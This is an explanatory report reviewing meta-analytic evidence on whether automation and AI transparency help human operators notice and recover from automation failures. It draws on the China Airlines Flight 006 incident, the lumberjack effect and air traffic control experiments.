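# Does transparency keep people in the loop? Meta-analytic evidence on automation and AI transparency, failure recovery, situation awareness and trust

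## What is the out-of-the-loop problem, and why might transparency solve it?

Automation does much of the routine work in cockpits and control rooms, and increasingly in cars, while a person watches over it and steps in when something goes wrong. People in this role tend to step in badly, which is called the out-of-the-loop problem. Specialists in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have documented it since the 1970s. They most often propose transparency as the remedy, which means showing the person what the system is doing, why, and with what expected result. Many experiments have tested transparency, and several research teams have combined the results in meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies), which do not fully agree.

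### China Airlines Flight 006

On February 19, 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet, about ten hours into a flight from Taipei to Los Angeles, when its outer right engine lost power. Losing one engine at that height is a nuisance rather than an emergency for a four-engine aircraft. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), crews had handled trouble with the same engine on two earlier flights without incident.

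With thrust missing on the right, the aircraft tended to roll that way. The autopilot could not control the rudder, so it used the wing surfaces alone and turned the control wheel further and further to the left to keep the wings level. The captain's training called for switching the autopilot off, but he left it on and concentrated on the falling airspeed. After 3 minutes and 40 seconds he disconnected it to get the nose down faster. By then the aircraft had banked more than 45 degrees to the right. It rolled over and dived into cloud. The captain no longer knew which way was up, and he regained stable flight only at 9,500 feet. Two of the 274 people on board suffered serious injuries.

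The board concluded that the captain had allowed himself to remain "removed from the 'control loop'", and that the autopilot had masked the approaching loss of control. If he had been flying by hand, he would have had to make the growing corrections himself and would probably have been more alert to them. Investigators also considered fatigue, since it was past two in the morning in Taiwan, but decided the evidence pointed to distraction and over-reliance on the autopilot.

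The autopilot reached the limit of what it could do, and the person supervising it did not realise this. Although nothing broke, researchers in this field usually count such events as automation failures, along with software bugs and dead batteries, because the system stops doing what its user expects.

### Out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity

The psychologist Christopher Wickens uses the term out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity for the poor human response to an unexpected automation failure. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, divides it into three breakdowns:

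- **Not noticing.** People stop checking a system that has long worked well, a habit known as complacency. Wickens cites the China Airlines flight as an example.
- **Not understanding.** The person sees that something is wrong but cannot tell what. People remember what they have done themselves better than what they have merely watched (psychologists call this the generation effect), so someone who has stopped making the decisions has a weaker grasp of where things stand. Much automation also gives little sign of what it is doing and why.
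- **Loss of skill.** Pilots who rarely fly by hand get worse at it, much as people with calculators forget long division.

Flight 006 shows the first two. The captain missed the roll while the autopilot was on, and the NTSB said he was "confused by it" after he took over. Loss of skill is less evident, because he had passed two simulator checks in the year before the accident and the board did not name faded flying skill as a cause.

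People tend to respond worst to the first failure of automation that has always worked for them. Wickens, in *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, points out that a rare failure can be familiar to engineers, who see the whole population of users, even though the typical user has never met it. If the automation in an experiment fails every few trials, participants learn to expect failures, so their later responses are weak evidence of how a pilot would respond when an autopilot that has worked for years fails.

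### Situation awareness and the degree of automation

Situation awareness is one of two further ideas that connect the problem to its proposed solution. Mica Endsley defined it in the 1980s, and the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US expert committee's review, still defines it the same way. It has three levels: perceiving the environment, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A pilot with all three sees another aircraft on the display, understands that it is converging at the same altitude, and predicts that the two will meet within a minute. Wickens links failure to notice with a loss at the first level and failure to understand with a loss at the second.

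The other idea is the degree of automation, meaning how much of a person's mental and physical work the machine takes over. It has two components, stage and level. The stage is the kind of work: filtering information, assessing the situation, deciding what to do, or doing it. The level is how much of the work the machine does within a stage. Wickens illustrates both with a collision-avoidance aid for pilots, using only the two middle stages for simplicity.

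| | Assessing the situation (earlier stage) | Deciding what to do (later stage) |
|---|---|---|
| Low level | Shows all nearby aircraft | Offers possible manoeuvres: "climb or turn left" |
| High level | Shows only the aircraft most likely to be a threat | Picks one manoeuvre, "climb, climb", and sometimes carries it out |

Moving down the table or to the right raises the degree of automation. The scale gives only an order, and some systems can't be ranked against each other. For example, an aid that singles out the likeliest threat can't be ranked against one that offers a choice of manoeuvres, because the first has the higher level and the second the later stage.

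### What a meta-analysis does

Single experiments on the degree of automation gave conflicting results, which is the usual reason for doing a meta-analysis. The studies rarely share a measure. One team records the seconds that operators take to detect a fault, another the percentage of conflicts they resolve. The analyst therefore converts each result to an effect size. A common one, written *d*, is the difference between two conditions divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread:

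*d* = (average in one condition − average in the other) / standard deviation

Suppose operators detect a fault in 8 seconds on average with a transparent display and in 10 seconds without it, and the standard deviation is 4 seconds. The advantage of the display is then *d* = 0.5. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

The next step is to average the effect sizes, giving more weight to more precise studies. A random-effects average allows the true effect to differ between studies, which is likely when some participants supervise drones and others drive cars. Each study's weight is 1/(*v* + *T*²), where *v* is the uncertainty due to its limited sample and *T*² is the variance of the true effects across studies. This variation beyond chance is called heterogeneity, and when it is large, the average can be misleading.

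Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that the average effect is 0.4, with a standard error of 0.08, and *T* is 0.3. The 95 percent confidence interval for the average runs from about 0.24 to 0.56, so the feature clearly helps on average. The prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a new, comparable study should fall, runs from about −0.2 to 1.0. A designer who adds the feature to a new system might therefore see a large improvement, no change, or slight harm.

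A cruder approach is to count how many studies found a statistically significant effect. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) does something close to this for 17 transparency experiments, marking each outcome as an improvement, a decline or no effect. Such a tally is easy to read and shows how the studies differ, but small samples distort it. Suppose the true effect is 0.4 everywhere and ten teams each test 25 people per condition. Each team has less than a one-in-three chance of a significant result, so only about three will find one, and the effect will appear to be absent in most studies. Pooling the ten experiments, with 500 people in all, would leave very little doubt that the effect exists.

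### The lumberjack pattern

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team worked with ranks. Within each experiment they ranked the conditions by degree of automation, with manual work at the bottom, and again by how well people performed. Conditions tied on performance unless the difference between them was statistically significant. The team then used Kendall's tau, a correlation that runs from −1 (opposite orders) to +1 (the same order), to measure how well the two rankings agreed, and averaged the result across experiments.

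| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance, automation working | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance and, less consistently, with lower workload. It was also associated with worse performance when people had to take the task back, and with poorer situation awareness. Wickens summarizes this pattern with the lumberjack analogy, in which taller trees fall harder.

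Wickens describes an experiment that shows this pattern, using a simulated robotic arm of the kind astronauts operate. Some participants steered the arm by hand, some followed an orange guidance line on the screen, and some supervised an autopilot that followed the line for them. The guidance was perfect through several hours of practice and six trials. On the seventh trial, the system had the wrong coordinates, so the line led into a table, and the proximity warning also failed. Performance improved with each step up in automation while the guidance was correct, but people supervising the autopilot did worst when it was wrong. Those who followed the guidance line themselves did better than those steering without it when the guidance was correct, and were at little disadvantage when it failed.

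Onnasch and colleagues saw a similar divide across studies. In the six experiments that compared help with assessing a situation against help with choosing an action, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68 and the correlation with failure performance fell to −0.90. They considered this boundary critical, reasoning that people who still choose their own actions stay more aware of the situation. The −0.90 deserves caution because, judging by the correlations for individual experiments, it averages only two of them.

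A tau of −0.34 describes how consistently the rankings ran in opposite directions, not how much worse people performed, so it is not comparable to a *d*. Scoring every non-significant difference as a tie can also hide real effects in small experiments, so the method may understate the trend. The situation-awareness result combines direct tests of what people knew with indirect signs, such as following wrong advice without spotting the error. Following wrong advice is already a poor response to an automation failure, so it is weak evidence that lost awareness *causes* poor responses. Wickens calls the effect on awareness weak and notes that the correlation does not establish a cause.

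Most of the participants were students. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues acknowledge in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that having few real operators in complex settings was a drawback. They were responding to Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who had tested professional crews in a nuclear power plant simulation and found that more automation did not make the crews worse at handling failures. On one measure, it improved their situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt more generally that models of this type describe what operators do in complex systems.

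The reply is mainly that the failure in the nuclear study was a valve in the plant, while the computerised procedures that supported the crew kept working. Good support ought to help people deal with a broken valve, so the result does not show how they would have coped if the support itself had failed. The study also had no measure of routine performance, and the operators' own ratings of being out of the loop rose with automation. These objections are reasonable, but they leave the lumberjack pattern untested in that control room. Wickens and colleagues call its application to real work settings an open issue.

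### What counts as transparency

Van de Merwe and colleagues explain that "transparency" has two nearly opposite meanings in research on automation. It can mean "seeing through", where the technology is so unobtrusive that its user forgets it, as when someone steers a remote robot with so little delay that they seem to be handling the objects themselves. It can also mean "seeing into", where the system is made more visible so that its user can follow what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Research on the out-of-the-loop problem almost always uses the second meaning, as does the rest of this report.

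Transparency, as Wickens uses the term, includes written or graphic explanations, a statement of the system's confidence in its advice, and a clear display of the raw data the automation is processing, which lets a person check its work. It also includes training users beforehand in how the system works and when it is likely to fail.

The most widely used framework comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed what they call the SAT model, which sorts the information an automated "agent" can give into three levels:

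1. its current state, goals and proposed actions;
2. its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account;
3. its projection of what will happen, with the likelihood of success and the uncertainty.

A collision-avoidance aid at the first level would recommend a climb. At the second level, it would add that the other aircraft is descending and that a turn would bring a third aircraft too close. At the third level, it would show the expected separation after the climb and the uncertainty in that estimate.

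The SAT levels resemble Endsley's, but they describe what is on the screen rather than what is in a person's head. Each of Endsley's levels also builds on the one before, whereas a designer can leave out an SAT level. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and the predicted outcome. Eight of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed used the SAT model to design their displays. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* later extended the model to transparency in both directions, on the grounds that a machine teammate also needs information about the human.

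Chen and colleagues hoped transparency would calibrate trust, matching it to the system's actual reliability so that people accept good advice and override bad advice. They did not expect it simply to raise trust, because a display that reveals an unreliable system should make people trust it less.

### The free-lunch hypothesis

Wickens's argument for transparency starts from the lumberjack pattern, in which a higher degree of automation helps more in normal operation but does more harm when it fails. Suppose this harm comes from lost situation awareness, and in particular from not understanding what the automation is doing. People may understand less because they no longer make the decisions, or because they cannot see how the automation is working.

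If people fall out of the loop because they no longer make the decisions, one remedy is to hand some decisions back. In the collision example, the aid would show the threat and leave the manoeuvre to the pilot. Because the automation does less, its failures should do less harm, but it also provides less of the benefit it was introduced for. Wickens describes this option as "no Free Lunch".

If the out-of-the-loop problem arises because people cannot see into the system, designers could keep the high degree of automation and add a transparent display. People should then cope better when the automation fails, and performance should be no worse while it works. An experiment that measures only routine performance, or only failures, can check just one of these two predictions. Wickens and colleagues tested this hypothesis with air traffic controllers.

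Transparency may have drawbacks and limits. A transparent display gives people more to read, and Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise with the amount of information unless good design offset it. A display also cannot restore a manual skill that has faded from disuse. In their 2014 meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues checked whether performance dropped less when the automation failed if its displays were clearer. They found no such relation, but had too few studies to rule one out.

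The more serious doubt is that transparency may do much more to help people understand a problem than to help them notice it. The National Academies committee judged that real-time transparency compensates significantly for out-of-the-loop deficits. But it also warned that greater transparency "will only help once human attention is directed to the AI system", and it expected people to monitor such systems poorly when they have other things to do.

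On Flight 006, for example, the instrument that showed the aircraft rolling was working and sat directly beside the airspeed indicator the captain was watching. According to the NTSB, he did not notice what it showed until he disconnected the autopilot.

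## Does transparency improve performance on average?

Two syntheses from 2023 reached different conclusions. Sargent, Walters and Wickens pooled a broad set of studies and found that people using transparent automation make far fewer errors and work somewhat faster. Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *The Effects of Automation Transparency on Human Performance*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, pooled only ten experiments that she considered comparable and could not conclude that transparency helps on average. Her result gives designers a reason to test a transparent display before adding it.

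### A large benefit across many kinds of study

Sargent and colleagues used transparency in Wickens's broad sense, which covers raw data, confidence ratings and instructions as well as explanations. They included both experiments that introduced transparency and experiments that increased it. In *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, the slides of a talk about her thesis, Rajabiyazdi counts 81 studies in their pool, compared with 17 in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues. She also notes that Sargent and colleagues did not specify how they decided which studies to compare with which.

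*Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026), a master's thesis at Colorado State University, gives the meta-analysis's effect on errors as −0.99, meaning fewer errors with transparency. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) describes the same finding as a large benefit to accuracy and adds that the benefit to speed was medium. Neither account is an outside check on the result, because Wickens co-wrote both the meta-analysis and the 2025 paper and co-advised Short's thesis.

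An effect of 0.99 is very large for a change to a display. If people using an opaque decision aid get 20 percent of their decisions wrong on average, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points across people, a transparent version with this effect would lower the average to about 12 percent. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical person with the transparent display would do better than about 84 percent of people without it.

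The same effect size can also describe a much smaller improvement. If the standard deviation is only 3 points, a *d* of 0.99 means a fall from 20 percent to 17. Students doing a simplified task in an experiment may well vary less than a workforce of mixed ages and experience. The effect of transparency was large relative to the spread among participants, but a designer needs the original units to judge whether transparency is worth adding.

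Most of the evidence behind the overall figure seems to come from tasks in which the automation was working. Short gives effects on errors of −1.02 for routine tasks and −0.44 for recovery after a failure. If the overall −0.99 is a weighted average of those two, the failure results make up only about a twentieth of the weight. The overall figure is therefore weak evidence about situations like the one the captain of Flight 006 faced.

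### Speed and workload

People can often make fewer mistakes by taking longer, so a gain in accuracy alone might only mean that a transparent display slowed them down. The medium-sized improvement in speed is evidence against this. It is also a little surprising, because transparent displays give people more to read.

One possible reason is that the display saves people the work of finding the information elsewhere or reconstructing the system's reasoning. Among the experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, some found that people responded faster to system upsets, started evasive manoeuvres sooner, or needed less time to judge whether a proposed plan was valid. Each of these tasks requires a person to work out what is happening before acting, which the display may make easier.

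*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) cites Sargent and colleagues and two narrative reviews as indicating that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without slowing their decisions or increasing their perceived workload. This does not show that transparency reduces workload, but it bears on Chen and colleagues' worry that more information would mean more work.

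Individual experiments differ in their results for decision time and workload. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff et al., 2024), participants assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions with the help of automated advice. They made correct decisions faster and reported a lower workload with a highly transparent display than with a moderately transparent one. Earlier studies of similar tasks had found longer decision times or no change in workload. Gegoff and colleagues think their results differed probably because they used icons and graphics where others had mostly used text. This is plausible, but the studies also differed in other ways.

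### Ten comparable experiments

Rajabiyazdi doubted that the experiments in this literature should be averaged together. She titled two slides "Transparency is a mess" and "Are we comparing apples to bananas?" Some researchers add a line of text to a blank screen, while others replace a whole interface.

She took her solution largely from methods for reviewing complex interventions, which are common in health research. There, a reviewer often begins with a logic model, a diagram of how an intervention is supposed to produce its result. For a transparent display, the diagram might run from the information on the screen to what the person understands, then to the decision they make, and finally to how well the task goes. The diagram makes it easier to see where two experiments differ, for example in the information they disclose or the skills of the people who receive it.

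To decide which differences mattered, Rajabiyazdi used the Complexity Assessment Tool for Systematic Reviews, a checklist with six core dimensions. Published transparency experiments contained no information on three of them: the organisational levels the intervention targets, how flexibly people can implement it, and how skilled the experimenters are at delivering it. The remaining three were the components of the transparent display, the tasks participants did, and the skills they needed.

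She then set five conditions for including an experiment:

- It was a randomised controlled trial.
- Participants faced uncertainty and had something at stake.
- Transparency meant disclosing information about the automation.
- The experiment allowed at least one of three comparisons that she had defined in advance.
- The researchers measured task performance, trust, workload, situation awareness or reliance on the automation.

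Of 660 articles on "seeing into" automation, 34 met the conditions for inclusion. Another 629 articles from reference lists yielded ten more. The 44 articles contained 46 experiments, 30 of which measured task performance.

The three comparisons sort experiments by how many types of information the transparent display adds. The collision-avoidance aid from earlier can illustrate them.

| Comparison | Added to the display | Example, for an aid that recommends a climb |
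|---|---|---|
| 1 | One type of information | The reason for the climb |
| 2 | Two types | The reason and the expected separation |
| 3 | More than two types | The reason, the expected separation, and the aid's confidence |

This is stricter than pooling every contrast between more and less transparency, but the experiments within a comparison can still vary a good deal. The first comparison includes experiments that add one type of information to a display with none and experiments that add one to a display that already has many. In one of the patterns she describes, the control display has eight types and the transparent display has nine, and the ninth might well help less than the first. Two experiments in the same comparison can also add quite different types of information, such as a reason in one and a confidence rating in the other.

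Rajabiyazdi next converted each result to a *d*, using the experiment's design, its sample size and its F statistic. F compares the variation between conditions with the variation within them, and researchers often report it when they leave out standard deviations. For two separate groups of *n* people each, the conversion is

*d* = √(2*F* / *n*)

An F of 5 with 20 people in each group gives a *d* of about 0.71. F is never negative, so the analyst has to look at the group averages to see which group did better. If the same people used both displays, the analyst also needs the correlation between their two scores. If an experiment tested three displays and only one overall F is available, the analyst can't work out the difference between the first display and the second.

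The result Rajabiyazdi presents in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* comes from ten experiments that each added one type of information. For studies comparable to these ten, she states that "we cannot conclude that, on average, transparency intervention improves task performance." The average effect was too uncertain to rule out zero. This does not show that transparency has no effect, because an interval that includes zero may also include a useful benefit.

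She also grouped the experiments by number of tasks and by skill required to look for settings where transparency helps or harms, but ten experiments are too few for that. Participants had one task in two experiments, two tasks in another two, and more than two in the other six. Eight experiments required a middle level of skill, one required less and one required more.

She went further than the pooled result and concluded that there was little evidence for transparency as a general design principle. In the abstract for her talk to TorCHI, a Toronto human-computer interaction group, she wrote that different ways of implementing transparency had produced contradictory results even in similar settings. Her slides cite a 2016 experiment by Mercado and colleagues in which transparency improved performance. In a 2019 experiment by Adhikari and colleagues, people performed worse when they had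 more information about a machine-learning system's reasoning, yet said they understood it better. In her own experiment with a machine-learning aid for maintenance decisions, she found no benefit from showing the aid's reasoning.

### What to expect from a new system

The prediction interval matters more than the average to a designer adding a transparent display to a new system. Rajabiyazdi used one in her talk. The following numbers are not her results but invented ones that show how to calculate the interval.

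Suppose ten studies give an average *d* of 0.30 in favour of transparency. The standard error of the average is 0.15, and the standard deviation of the true effects between studies is 0.45. The 95 percent confidence interval is

0.30 ± 1.96 × 0.15, or about 0.01 to 0.59

The interval just excludes zero, so the analyst can report that transparency improves performance on average. The prediction interval has to include two kinds of uncertainty, because the average is not known exactly and a new system may lie well above or below it. The analyst adds the two variances and takes the square root:

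√(0.45² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.47

With only ten studies, the spread between them is itself a rough estimate. The usual formula allows for this by replacing 1.96 with a larger number from the *t* distribution. For ten studies it uses 8 degrees of freedom (the number of studies minus two), which gives 2.31. The 95 percent prediction interval is therefore

0.30 ± 2.31 × 0.47, or about −0.79 to 1.39

Based on the confidence interval, transparent displays of this kind have probably helped more than they have hurt. But the prediction interval is wide enough that the next one could help enormously or do serious harm, and there is a bit more than a one-in-four chance that the true effect in the new system is negative. Transparency would still be the better bet if the designer had to choose blindly, but a trial with real users would be well worth running.

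More studies of the same kind would improve the first answer much more than the second. The table keeps the average and the spread between studies the same and changes only the number of studies.

| Studies pooled | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 to 0.59 | −0.79 to 1.39 |
| 20 | 0.09 to 0.51 | −0.67 to 1.27 |
| 80 | 0.20 to 0.40 | −0.60 to 1.20 |

With 80 studies, the average effect is clearly positive, but the range of effects a designer could expect from a new system has barely narrowed. That range reflects real differences between displays, tasks and users, so to narrow it, researchers would have to find out which of those differences matter.

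If true effects varied this widely, harmful displays should be fairly common, yet published experiments rarely report them. Short cites five experiments that found no gain in accuracy and says that none found a statistically significant loss. That claim is too strong, because Tatasciore and colleagues cite an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which more transparency made people worse at telling correct from incorrect advice. Still, significant losses seem unusual. This is some evidence that most true effects are positive, though less than it might appear, because an experiment with 25 people per condition has only about a one-in-ten chance of finding a significant loss when a display does slight harm (a *d* of −0.2).

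### Why the two syntheses disagree

Low statistical power is the most obvious explanation. In the invented example, even if the true average were exactly 0.30, a ten-study analysis would have only about an even chance of detecting it. A small increase in the standard error, from 0.15 to 0.16, would also extend the confidence interval to just below zero and change the conclusion from "transparency helps on average" to "we cannot conclude that it does".

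But low power is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If the true average for Rajabiyazdi's ten experiments were as high as 0.99, her analysis would have had about a 90 percent chance of detecting it even with a standard error of 0.30, twice the one in the example. Either the true effect in her ten experiments is smaller than the one Sargent and colleagues reported, or their figure is too high, or both.

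There is good reason to expect a smaller effect in her experiments, because each added only one type of information. A broad pool also includes experiments that add several types at once, and a bigger change to the display may well have a bigger effect.

An experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues tested both kinds of change. They asked 131 students to choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with advice from an automated aid that was right 75 percent of the time. The less transparent display showed how much weight the aid gave to each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery. The more transparent one added how the aid made its calculations, the environmental factors it used, and its predictions of how they would affect each plan. With this larger set of information, students used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported a lower workload. Separately,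 half of the students also saw whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in its advice. This single addition had no overall effect on any outcome.

Pharmer and colleagues found something similar with students steering a simulated ship away from collisions. In their second experiment, half of the participants saw the aid's confidence in its advice, but this information did not help them. In their first, all 72 participants received instructions explaining that the aid took the rules of navigation into account. They followed its advice more often, and steered more safely, than participants in an earlier study. But the earlier study used a version of the aid that did not consider those rules, so the improvement could have come from the explanation, the new algorithm, or differences between the two groups. An analyst who accepted only randomised comparisons, as Rajabiyazdi did, would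 have to leave out this favourable result and keep the null result from the second experiment.

These two papers fit the idea that small additions have small effects, but they do not establish it. The only addition in both was a confidence rating, which may just be a weak form of transparency. Tatasciore and colleagues prefer not to call it transparency, because it gives the odds that the advice is right without showing how the system reached that advice. Sargent and colleagues counted it as transparency. Such differences in definition change which experiments a meta-analysis includes, and therefore its average result.

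Incomplete reporting also limits which experiments an analyst can use. Rajabiyazdi found that some researchers omitted results, reported them selectively, or gave them in a form she could not convert to an effect size. These gaps are unlikely to be random, because researchers tend to give full statistics for a significant difference but may say only that the displays did not differ when the result is non-significant. When an analyst has to drop such non-significant results, the average effect goes up.

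Publication bias works in the same direction, because experiments that find nothing are less likely to be published. In the earlier example of ten teams, with a true effect of 0.4 and 25 people per condition, a difference has to reach about 0.57 to be statistically significant. If journals published only the significant results in favour of transparency, the published average would be about 0.74, nearly twice the true effect. Real journals are not that strict, and van de Merwe and colleagues found plenty of published null results. But when all the studies have been selected in the same way, pooling more of them makes the average more precise without removing the bias.

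Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed publication bias or the quality of the individual studies when she presented her results. Correcting for publication bias usually lowers an average, so a correction is unlikely to reveal a large benefit in her data. Publication bias is a more serious concern for the figure of 0.99. The thesis is still the latest entry on her *Publications* page, so she does not seem to have published a journal version with those checks.

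*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026) is a newer meta-analysis on a related subject, explanations from machine-learning systems. It reports only small gains from adding explanations to AI advice, and larger gains in studies at higher risk of bias. If older experiments on automation follow the same pattern, designers can expect an average benefit from transparency that is positive but well below 0.99.

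## Does transparency help at the moment automation fails?

Transparency probably helps when automation fails, but there is much less evidence for this than for its benefits in routine work. Few experiments recreate the central case of the out-of-the-loop problem, in which a system fails for the first time after working well for a long time. In one that does, a display of aircraft altitudes helped people with air traffic control experience cope with an automated adviser's first mistake. Such a display helps only while its own information is correct, and one faulty sensor can give both the automation and the display wrong data.

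### First failures and repeated errors

People respond worst to the first failure of automation that has always worked for them, and tend to detect later failures better. In an experiment where an aid gives wrong advice on 20 randomly chosen trials out of 100, participants soon have a reason to check each recommendation. The experiment then measures how well people tell good advice from bad once they expect some errors.

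Most laboratory experiments nevertheless use repeated errors, and only a handful examine a single failure. A likely reason is that single-failure experiments take more time and more participants. A participant can experience a first failure only once, so hours of practice may yield one useful observation, as in the robotic-arm experiment. Each display also needs its own group of people, because a second failure would no longer come as a surprise.

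A hypothetical calculation shows how expensive this is. Suppose 50 percent of people cope with a first failure when they have an opaque display, and 70 percent cope when they have a transparent one. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with one yes-or-no result per person, the number of people needed for each display is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.2² ≈ 90

That makes 180 people in all. If each person instead experienced 20 failures, and people's underlying success rates had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, 13 people per display would be enough. Researchers need far fewer people if they repeat the failure, but they then learn how people handle failures they have come to expect.

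The same reasoning suggests a remedy that doesn't involve displays. Wickens recommends exposing people to a failure during training, which he calls "inoculation", so that they have already experienced one before they face one at work. Designers can also explain in advance how a system might fail, for example that a self-driving car's sensors may miss low-contrast objects in poor visibility. But Wickens notes that people learn more robustly from experience than from description.

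### Twelve of fifteen studies

Wickens calls transparency "one of the great success stories" of research on people and automation. He bases this on a 2022 review that he published with Helton and other colleagues. Of 15 studies, 12 found that transparency reduced the harm from an automation failure, and some of those found that it eliminated the harm. None found that transparency increased it.

All 12 studies favoured transparency. If transparency made no difference and each study were equally likely to come out either way, this would happen about once in 4,000 attempts. The result is therefore good evidence that transparency has helped in at least some of these settings.

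The count doesn't measure how much transparency helped, because a study that found slightly fewer missed failures counts the same as one that found complete recovery. It also covers performance losses from automation failures in general, so some of the 15 studies may have used repeated errors.

The results are also more consistent than one would expect from small experiments. Sargent and colleagues put the average effect of transparency on errors after a failure at 0.44. An experiment with 25 people per display has about a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant effect of that size, so about five of 15 such experiments should succeed. To expect 12 successes, the true effect would have to be about 0.8. The studies may have been larger or more sensitive than assumed here, the reviewers may have counted improvements that were not statistically significant as successes, or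 researchers may have left some disappointing results unpublished.

It is reassuring that none of the 15 studies found harm, but the sample is small. If 18 percent of all comparable studies found harm, a random sample of 15 would still include none of them about one time in 20. Small experiments also tend to miss slight harm. Rajabiyazdi cites a 2019 experiment by Skraaning and Jamieson in which disclosing more information was associated with worse performance as the automation became more capable, although that result may not concern failures.

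### How large is the benefit?

Sargent and colleagues separated routine tasks from recovery after a failure. Short gives their effect sizes. A negative effect size for errors means that people made fewer errors with transparency.

| Outcome | Routine tasks | Recovery after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | −1.02 | −0.44 |
| Trust | +0.72 | +1.12 |
| Dependence | +0.22 | +0.92 |

Transparency reduced errors both when automation worked and when it failed, as the free-lunch hypothesis predicts. The effect size was less than half as large after a failure, which is disappointing for a remedy aimed at failures. However, this may understate the benefit, because effect sizes shrink when people's results vary more, and they may vary much more when automation fails.

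A smaller effect size can represent a much larger improvement, as an invented example shows. Suppose people get 10 percent of routine decisions wrong on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. An effect of 1.02 would lower the error rate by about 5 points. Suppose also that half of all people mishandle a first failure. Because each person either copes or doesn't, the standard deviation is 50 points, and an effect of 0.44 would lower the proportion who mishandle it by about 22 points, from 50 percent to 28.

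The figure of 0.44 is based on limited data. By the calculation in the previous section, failure results seem to account for only about a twentieth of the weight in the overall average for errors. That is surprisingly little if 15 studies of failure already existed, but some of them may have measured response time or another outcome instead of errors. The count and the meta-analysis probably share experiments, and Wickens worked on both, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

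The result for dependence is harder to interpret. With transparency, people depended more on automation that had failed, but they also made fewer errors, which suggests they weren't simply following more wrong advice. They may have kept using the automation because they could see what had gone wrong and when it was safe to rely on it again. The two averages may also come from different experiments. A designer would want to know which explanation is right, because people should return to a useful system but not follow it while it is wrong.

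### Air traffic controllers and a bad recommendation

The most direct test of the free-lunch hypothesis comes from Fitri Trapsilawati's doctoral research in Singapore. Air traffic controllers have to keep aircraft on time and out of one another's protected zones. Their radar screen shows traffic from above, which makes conflicts between climbing or descending aircraft hard to picture.

Trapsilawati tested a conflict-resolution aid and a vertical situation display. The aid recommends a manoeuvre, such as a climb, which the controller can accept or reject. The display shows the aircraft from the side, with altitude plotted against the track over the ground, so the controller can check whether a recommended climb would bring the aircraft too close to other traffic. Wickens treats the display as a form of transparency because it shows the raw data that the aid processes.

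His account combines two experiments with 48 participants, all with experience of air traffic control. Half had the vertical display. Participants managed traffic for several blocks with an aid that was always right. Then the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would put the aircraft in conflict with another. The researchers measured the percentage of conflicts that participants resolved, and analysed this first failure separately.

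Trapsilawati, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Integration of conflict resolution automation and vertical situation display*, report that while the aid was working, it improved conflict resolution by 13.7 percent and lowered workload by 46.4 percent compared with manual control. The vertical display improved routine performance a little more and also reduced workload, even though controllers had another display to look at.

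Performance dropped sharply at the first failure, but much less for participants who had the vertical display. Trapsilawati and colleagues report that the display reduced the drop by 30 percent, or possibly by 30 percentage points, since their wording allows either reading. For example, if success fell from 90 percent to 50 percent without the display, recovering 30 percent of the loss would bring it to 62 percent, while a gain of 30 points would bring it to 80 percent. Wickens describes a "large reduction" in the loss, which fits the higher figure better. On either reading, the display helped at the failure without harming routine performance, which is the result Wickens was looking for.

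The team also tested situation awareness with questions about the airspace, such as the relative altitude of a particular flight. Participants with the vertical display scored higher in every condition. The gain in awareness was greater when the aid was perfectly reliable, although the display improved performance most when the aid failed.

The size of the benefit is uncertain because each person experienced only one first failure. For example, if 12 of 24 people coped without the display and 19 of 24 coped with it, the difference would be 29 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 3 to 55. Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017) offer some further support in *Transparency and Conflict Resolution Automation Reliability in Air Traffic Control*, where they found that both tools benefited novices and professional controllers, in light and heavy traffic, even when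 the aid was imperfect.

It is less clear that the benefit came from seeing into the automation. A side view of the traffic should help even a controller with no automated aid, and a generally better instrument would be expected to improve awareness in every condition, as this one did. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for other kinds of transparency, such as a written explanation of why the aid recommends a climb, though this is no reason to leave the display out of a control room. The vertical display might not even count as transparency under Rajabiyazdi's narrower definition, which requires disclosing information about the automation.

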